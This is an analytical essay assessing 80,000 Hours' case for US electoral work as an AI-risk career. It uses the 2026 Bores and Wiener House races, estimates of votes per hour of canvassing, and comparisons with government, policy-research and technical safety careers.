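Bores and Wiener both ran for open House seats in 2026. Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, on 23 June. Micah Lasher led him 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decided who would win the seat. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026) lists eight candidates and records that Nadler, the retiring member, endorsed Lasher in February.

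Wiener won in San Francisco. His opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan, conceded the day after the November election, when Wiener led by 55.5% to 44.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*).

One win and one loss are too few to estimate a success rate. Neither race tests the claim that a first-time candidate has a good chance, because both men were sitting state legislators with well-known bills behind them, and Wiener had held elected office since 2011. His victory fits 80,000 Hours' view that a state seat can lead to higher office, and Bores's narrow defeat is at least consistent with it.

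It is also hard to tell from the results how much the AI industry's money mattered. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) report in *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat* that AI giants spent tens of millions of dollars on the New York race. In an EA Forum post before the primary, Tom Smith, a volunteer for Bores, put one super PAC's spending against Bores at $10 million (super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections), but he also mentioned support for Bores from Anthropic. In San Francisco, 48 Hills called Wiener the candidate with the tech and real-estate industries behind him, so his win was hardly a victory over tech money. Analysts quoted in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) thought that tech-funded super PACs had mostly won by backing Democrats in safe districts. These super PACs could therefore have a good record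 even if their spending had no effect.

Vote counts also don't measure how much the seats matter for AI policy. If Lasher proves as active on AI as Bores would have been, Bores's defeat will have made little difference to AI policy.

### Working on campaigns

People who don't want to run can help a good candidate win. 80,000 Hours argues that some elections are close enough for a slightly better campaign to change the result. The presidency came down to 537 votes in Florida in 2000. In 2017, a random draw to break a tie in one district decided control of Virginia's lower house.

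80,000 Hours also thinks campaigns are short of talent. Staff often follow convention, intuition or the advice of consultants with something to sell, and too few look at research on which tactics win votes. Most campaigns are small and have more work than people, so a newcomer who does well can rise quickly and may move from a local race to a campaign for governor or president in the next cycle. Elected officials also hire campaign staff for policy jobs. Working on a losing campaign can help someone get a policy job too, as Julie Chon found after volunteering for John Kerry.

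Campaign jobs are short and often require moving, and few offer competitive pay or benefits. It can also be hard to find a candidate who cares enough about an issue like AI to spend political capital on it.

Some elections are very close, but a person choosing a campaign can't know in advance which ones will be. 80,000 Hours' evidence that better staff win elections is weaker. It contrasts Kamala Harris's failed bid for the 2020 Democratic nomination with her competitive run in 2024, and suggests that better management might have helped the first. But much besides her staff had changed by 2024. She was vice-president and had the nomination without a contested primary.

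80,000 Hours cites research suggesting that money matters less in campaigns than people assume, partly because so much of it arrives late. Smith agrees that late donations do less. He estimated that a $3,500 donation to Bores was worth about 25 votes on launch day and about four near the primary. But he thinks advertising matters a great deal, and points to the 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Iowa. Josh Turek was about 15 points behind before a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting him, and he won by about 25. The swing suggests that the advertising helped, but polls taken before and after can't show how much of the swing it caused.

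### The zero-sum objection

If one side of an election hires better people, the other side may respond by doing the same, and the two efforts may cancel out. 80,000 Hours accepts that there may be some truth in this and gives three replies:

- Campaigns don't compete perfectly, because talent and good ideas are scarce.
- Many elections have no serious contest at all, and there are too few skilled staff and too little funding to meet demand.
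- If thoughtful people join campaigns across the political spectrum, politics may become healthier whoever wins.

The scarcity of talent is a good answer in the short run, because opponents may not notice a better method in time to copy it before the election. The point about uncontested elections supports running for office more than working on campaigns. Staff are most likely to change the result in close races, where both parties also work hardest to match each other. The hope is that extra talent will make politics healthier even if it doesn't change who wins, but this depends on similar people joining the other party, which no individual can arrange.

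The objection is therefore strongest for swing districts, where the parties are fighting over control of Congress. In a primary that nobody else treats as a contest about AI, a few capable people could have a lasting advantage. The New York race shows that this advantage can disappear once the AI industry takes an interest.

### What an hour of canvassing is worth

Smith quantified the effect of a volunteer's work, which 80,000 Hours had not done. He estimated that a good canvasser talking to voters on Manhattan streets gained Bores about a third of a vote an hour, and a weaker one about a tenth. He also thought 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by about one percentage point.

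| | Good canvasser | Weaker canvasser |
|---|---|---|
| Votes gained per hour | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Votes gained in 100 hours | 33 | 10 |
| Rise in the chance of winning from 100 hours | 0.13 points | 0.04 points |
| Hours needed to raise the chance by one point | 750 | 2,500 |

Smith's count of close races allows a rough check on how much extra votes raise a candidate's chance of winning. About 2% of open-seat primaries, excluding those in three states with unusual rules, are decided by 100 votes or fewer. A given top-two candidate would be behind in half of these, so 100 more votes for that candidate would change the result about 1% of the time. Smith's figure for Bores implies 0.4%, which is lower but of the same order of magnitude.

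The estimate of votes per hour is much less certain. Smith took the number of good conversations that canvassers reported and reduced it to allow for polite voters, optimistic volunteers and people who would have backed Bores anyway. When he asked canvassers how many people they had persuaded, the answer was closer to one an hour, so the estimate depends on the size of this reduction. A trial that sent canvassers to randomly chosen blocks and compared the votes there with those elsewhere would give a more reliable number.

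These figures still give a sense of scale. If 100,000 people voted in the primary, a four-point gap would be 4,000 votes, which would take 12,000 hours of good canvassing to gain. Smith calculated that 100 motivated people handing out flyers all day for two weeks could gain about 3,000 votes and raise the chance of winning by 13 points. The figures also support 80,000 Hours' argument for skilled staff. An organiser who helped 50 weaker volunteers gain a fifth of a vote an hour, over 40 hours each, would add 200 votes. A good canvasser would need 600 hours to gain that many.

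Calculating the expected value also requires an estimate of what the seat is worth. In 2015, 80,000 Hours guessed that a member of Congress can redirect $750 million a year. On that guess, raising a candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $7.5 million for each year in office, or $10,000 per hour of good canvassing. But this assumes that the rival would do nothing useful with the seat. If the rival would do 90% as much good, the hourly value falls to $1,000. For AI policy, nobody has estimated either the value of the seat or the difference between the candidates.

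### Elections and short AI timelines

80,000 Hours recommends politics to people who expect transformative AI relatively soon. Elections have fixed dates, so the results come within a year or two, and people ready to run or take a junior campaign job can start within months. 80,000 Hours also guesses that laws and institutions will keep humans at least partly in charge of political decisions for the foreseeable future. It thinks candidates will probably still want human advisers even if AI takes over many campaign tasks.

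80,000 Hours' own account of life in a legislature weakens this argument for candidates. Committee places, floor time and access to leaders depend on seniority, loyalty and how vulnerable a member's seat is, so "building influence takes years". A new majority or president may also make a member's work irrelevant before it has any effect.

Campaign staff can help elect someone quickly, but a new candidate has to win and then gain influence. Someone who decided to run for the House after reading the review in March 2026, and needed a year or more to prepare, would be aiming for the November 2028 election and, if they won, would take office in January 2029. If the most important decisions about AI come within three to five years, as the 2025 guide supposed some readers might expect, they would have between two months and a little over two years in office to influence those decisions, nearly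 all of it as a first-term member.

The route can be long. Wiener wrote SB 1047 more than 13 years after first winning local office. Bores was much faster, but in a state legislature. For a reader with short AI timelines, the argument favours running for a state seat, or working for a candidate who already has a record on AI, over a first run for Congress.

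## Partisanship, personal fit and the comparison with other AI careers

Anyone who runs for office in the United States or works on a campaign has to pick a side, usually in public. 80,000 Hours warns that political work "colours your public profile for life". Someone who has worked for a Republican will find it harder to get a job with a Democrat later, and vice versa. Some think tanks also consider past employers, so 80,000 Hours advises readers who may want another policy job to ask someone who knows that field before joining a campaign.

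### Party affiliation and donations

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, written before the November 2026 midterm elections, extends this warning to donations. A person who has given money to one party is "effectively locked into that party" for many jobs, and may have no chance of a political appointment while the other party holds the White House. 80,000 Hours gives no cases or figures, so it is unclear how large a donation must be to matter.

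How much someone gives up by working for a party depends on which jobs they want. Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, so a campaign worker who hopes to become a staffer for the same party gives up little. People who want to be political appointees, the group Bowerman expected to have the most influence over AI policy, give up the most. With a Republican in the White House, someone who joins a Democratic campaign now is unlikely to get an appointment before January 2029. If the most important decisions about AI come within the next three to five years, that person would probably be unable to serve as an appointee for the first two. A Republican campaign worker could get an appointment sooner but might lose it in 2029, since the presidency has changed parties at each of the last three elections.

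Smith's figures for the Bores campaign imply that even $3,500 given on launch day raised the chance of winning by only about a tenth of a percentage point. That gain is too small to justify donating for a reader whose donation could keep them from getting a job in a Republican administration. But donating would barely affect the career of someone who will never work in government. If everyone worried about AI stayed neutral, the candidates who take up the issue would have to raise their money elsewhere, so it makes sense for most donations to come from people with no plans to work in government.

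### Tying AI safety to one party

80,000 Hours also warns government staff against "politicising AI safety", because opponents can dismiss the issue more easily if people associate it with one ideological camp. In 2023, Fenwick gave a similar warning about campaigns, but *US electoral politics* does not list this risk among the downsides of electoral work. The omission is surprising because a campaign ties an issue to a party more openly than a staff job does.

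So far, AI has not become clearly either party's issue. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* cites a Washington Post poll in which 51% of voters trusted neither party to handle AI, 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% trusted the Republicans. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who spent five months in the White House and was the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI "doomers" fit in better on the right than on the left. He thinks progressive critics of AI dislike the technology industry too much to believe it is about to build something very powerful.

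The best-known state laws on AI safety came from Democrats, including Wiener and Bores. If people worried about AI mostly help elect Democrats, AI safety could become a Democratic issue without anybody intending it. A primary in a safe seat carries less of this risk than a general election, because the other party has no reason to take the opposite position. The winner can reduce the risk further by looking for allies in the other party. 80,000 Hours points to two bipartisan bills in Congress, one that would require AI companies to submit new models for testing before release and one that would protect whistleblowers.

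### Choosing a candidate

Charity law prevents 80,000 Hours from recommending that readers work with particular candidates or parties. For electoral work, it lists types of campaign and the national committees of both parties. Its advisers can discuss whether a person would suit politics and point to other resources. 80,000 Hours can be more specific about other careers. Its review of technical governance, for example, names organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

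This is a serious limit, because the value of campaign work depends on who the candidate is. Suppose a reader can tell which of two candidates would be better on AI 60% of the time, and a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good. The expected benefit is then 60% minus 40%, or a fifth of what it would be if the reader always chose correctly. An hour of good canvassing that would be worth $1,000 with perfect choices is worth $200, and at 50% accuracy it is worth nothing. A candidate's record on AI makes the choice easier, which is a reason to prefer people who have already held office.

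80,000 Hours suggests that readers ask their networks for advice before committing to a campaign. Those networks may know one party much better than the other. The critic of Flynn's campaign said about 3% of effective altruists identify as right-wing, so a reader from that movement may struggle to find anyone who can judge a Republican candidate well.

### Value drift and being wary of politics

80,000 Hours now gives a more detailed explanation of how value drift happens than Todd did in 2014. As people make friends and get promoted within a political coalition, they find it harder to ask whether they could do more good elsewhere. They may end up working for their party's success and miss chances to cooperate with the other party or to leave politics.

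80,000 Hours cites no evidence on how often people who enter party politics to reduce AI risk come to put the party first. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because a person whose goals have shifted may sincerely believe that they have simply learned how politics works. They can also defend putting the party first by citing 80,000 Hours' own argument that party control matters a great deal.

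80,000 Hours thinks that a love of politics may not be essential. People who are not very ideological and are somewhat wary of politics might even do better, because they are less prone to partisanship, motivated reasoning and value drift. They still have to like the work enough to be good at it. This is plausible, but wariness could also slow a person's rise, since 80,000 Hours says that loyalty helps decide committee places and access to leaders. A wary person probably has the clearest advantage in a job such as analysing polls, where campaigns need someone to tell them unwelcome facts.

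### Who fits which job

Candidates need to enjoy talking to people all day, be likeable, and cope with public scrutiny and a high risk of failure. They also need to know the issues voters care about most, not just their own. An AI researcher may have the technical knowledge that 80,000 Hours wants in Congress and still dislike most of a candidate's work.

The requirements for campaign staff are looser. Campaigns want adaptable people who get things done. A newcomer needs only a couple of skills such as data analysis, project management, fundraising or advertising. Experience in retail or customer service also helps, because it involves dealing with the public.

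80,000 Hours wants government staff to understand AI, know how institutions work and be good at building trust. They should also be able to tolerate not knowing whether a policy they helped enact did any good. Success in Washington depends on networking and status as well as merit, and people who find that draining may be better suited to research or technical governance.

For campaign work, 80,000 Hours puts the most weight on the ability to think strategically about winning. It says many politically engaged people lack this ability because they commit the "pundit's fallacy" of recommending messages they find convincing themselves, rather than ones that would persuade an undecided voter. People who enter politics because of AI risk are likely to make this mistake, even if they are wary of politics. They may want AI to be the main message in a district where voters care more about rent. 80,000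 Hours thinks people can learn to do better if they are really interested in how others see things.

### Comparison with policy and technical careers

Campaigns produce a result on a fixed date, though a new member then needs time to gain influence. Progress in government is less predictable, but people already inside can act when an opportunity opens, and states move much faster than the federal government. Research tends to be slower. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* uses the Center for Security and Emerging Technology as its main example. The center began studying controls on AI exports in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* dates the first US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to October 2022. Even if the center's research contributed to that decision, it took about three years to do so. Several experts told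 80,000 Hours that much research on AI governance may prove useless.

Electoral work is the easiest of these paths to try. It requires no credentials, and volunteers can start within weeks. Campaign jobs are open to people who aren't US citizens, but many elected offices and most federal jobs are not. Senior federal jobs often require or favour an advanced degree, and getting a security clearance can take many months. Policy research mainly requires research experience.

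Technical safety research, which looks for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously, is harder to enter. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* reports a rough test from Google DeepMind, which was interested in research engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. This advice dates from 2023 or earlier, so employers may now look for other things. Technical governance, which applies technical knowledge to AI policy, requires less. People with only a bachelor's degree in computer science often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington.

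Technical researchers also have the best pay and job security. The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, and 80,000 Hours thinks AI safety researchers often earn more. They have many other jobs to fall back on and may be able to move into governance later, while campaign workers can't easily move into technical research. Technical governance pays much less than industry and is less secure. Government staff face long hours and high turnover, though people whose party is out of power often work for a while at research contractors such as RAND. Campaign jobs end with the election, but super PACs and party committees offer some permanent ones.

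The risk of doing harm is harder to compare. 80,000 Hours thinks people in government are more likely to do accidental harm than people in most other governance careers, because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. Officials may also give the impression that the government has the risks under control when it doesn't. A law can fail even when most people want it. Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but these laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, and illegal fentanyl kept pushing deaths up until 2022.

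Electing people who want to regulate AI could produce laws with the same weakness. Voters can remove a House member after two years, but some consequences of an election last much longer. In 2016, Senate Republicans refused to hold hearings for Merrick Garland, a Democratic nominee to the Supreme Court, and the next administration filled the seat. 80,000 Hours uses this example to show how much elections matter, but the example also shows how long the effects of backing the wrong candidate could last. Technical researchers can also do harm by making AI more capable, and some people in the field think certain approaches to safety would increase the danger.

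Whether electoral work is better than technical governance depends largely on what is preventing good policy. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies use restricted chips through the cloud, so replacing one member would have made little difference. The harder problem was writing rules that worked. Soon after the 2022 restrictions, the chipmaker Nvidia had a new chip for Chinese customers, with one specification changed just enough to fall below the limit. Technical experts can help prevent such mistakes. Elections matter more for policies that many politicians oppose, because expertise alone will not change their votes.

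### An advocate's view of political work

On 80,000 Hours' podcast in May 2026, Sneha Revanur discussed whether to work inside or outside government. At 15, she had founded Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI legislation and cosponsored both of Wiener's AI bills. The host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked whether she could have shaped such laws more effectively as a legislator's staffer. Revanur replied that California lets outside groups cosponsor bills, which gave Encode access to many of the negotiations. She added that groups in other states usually don't get this role, so her experience is a weaker argument against staff jobs elsewhere.

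Revanur acknowledged that industry lobbyists have had years to build relationships and can defeat a well-prepared campaign. Encode had to give up a requirement for outside audits to get SB 53 passed.

Qureshi also asked whether politics is too slow if very powerful AI is only a few years away. Revanur argued that the main benefit of the state laws is that they build states' capacity to regulate, which the states could use quickly if the federal government fails to act. She also thinks the 2028 presidential election could be the most important in US history, because the winner may have to make momentous decisions about AI. That would be a reason to work on a presidential campaign.

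Revanur's career advice, as Qureshi reports it, is relevant to value drift. She thinks advocates need two opposite habits of mind, the persuasion that politics rewards and the careful, critical analysis that people in AI safety reward. In her view, getting good at one tends to erode the other. An advocate can become so fluent in a message that they never ask whether they believe it. Campaign staff and candidates face the same danger, whether or not they are loyal to a party.

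### How 80,000 Hours ranks these paths

80,000 Hours used to rank its leading career paths by expected impact, assuming equal personal fit. Its 2026 list, *Top career paths*, drops the ranking and marks six paths as a "key bottleneck".

| Path | Place in the 2025 list | "Key bottleneck" in 2026 | Depth of investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electoral politics | Not included | Yes | Medium |
| AI policy in the US government | Part of AI governance, ranked first | No | Medium |
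| AI policy research | Part of AI governance, ranked first | No | In-depth |
| Technical governance | Part of AI governance, ranked first | Yes | In-depth |
| AI safety technical research | Second | No | Medium |

80,000 Hours labels its reviews of electoral politics, government AI policy, technical governance and technical research "Recommended", meaning that each path may be the best choice for someone well suited to it. Readers can't tell from the label how many people are well suited to a path, or what to do if they would be good at two of them. The paths also share this label even though 80,000 Hours investigated technical governance in more depth than electoral politics.

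AI safety advocacy gets a slightly weaker label, "Sometimes recommended", meaning it will be the best option for some people who are an especially good fit. In the same review, 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders picked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance, so the weaker label does not necessarily mean the work is less needed.

The "key bottleneck" mark suggests that a path is short of people, which would make one more good person there especially valuable. It doesn't show that electoral work has more impact than technical research for someone who could do either. Even when 80,000 Hours ranked its paths, it said the best opportunities in a lower-ranked path would often be better than most in a higher-ranked one.
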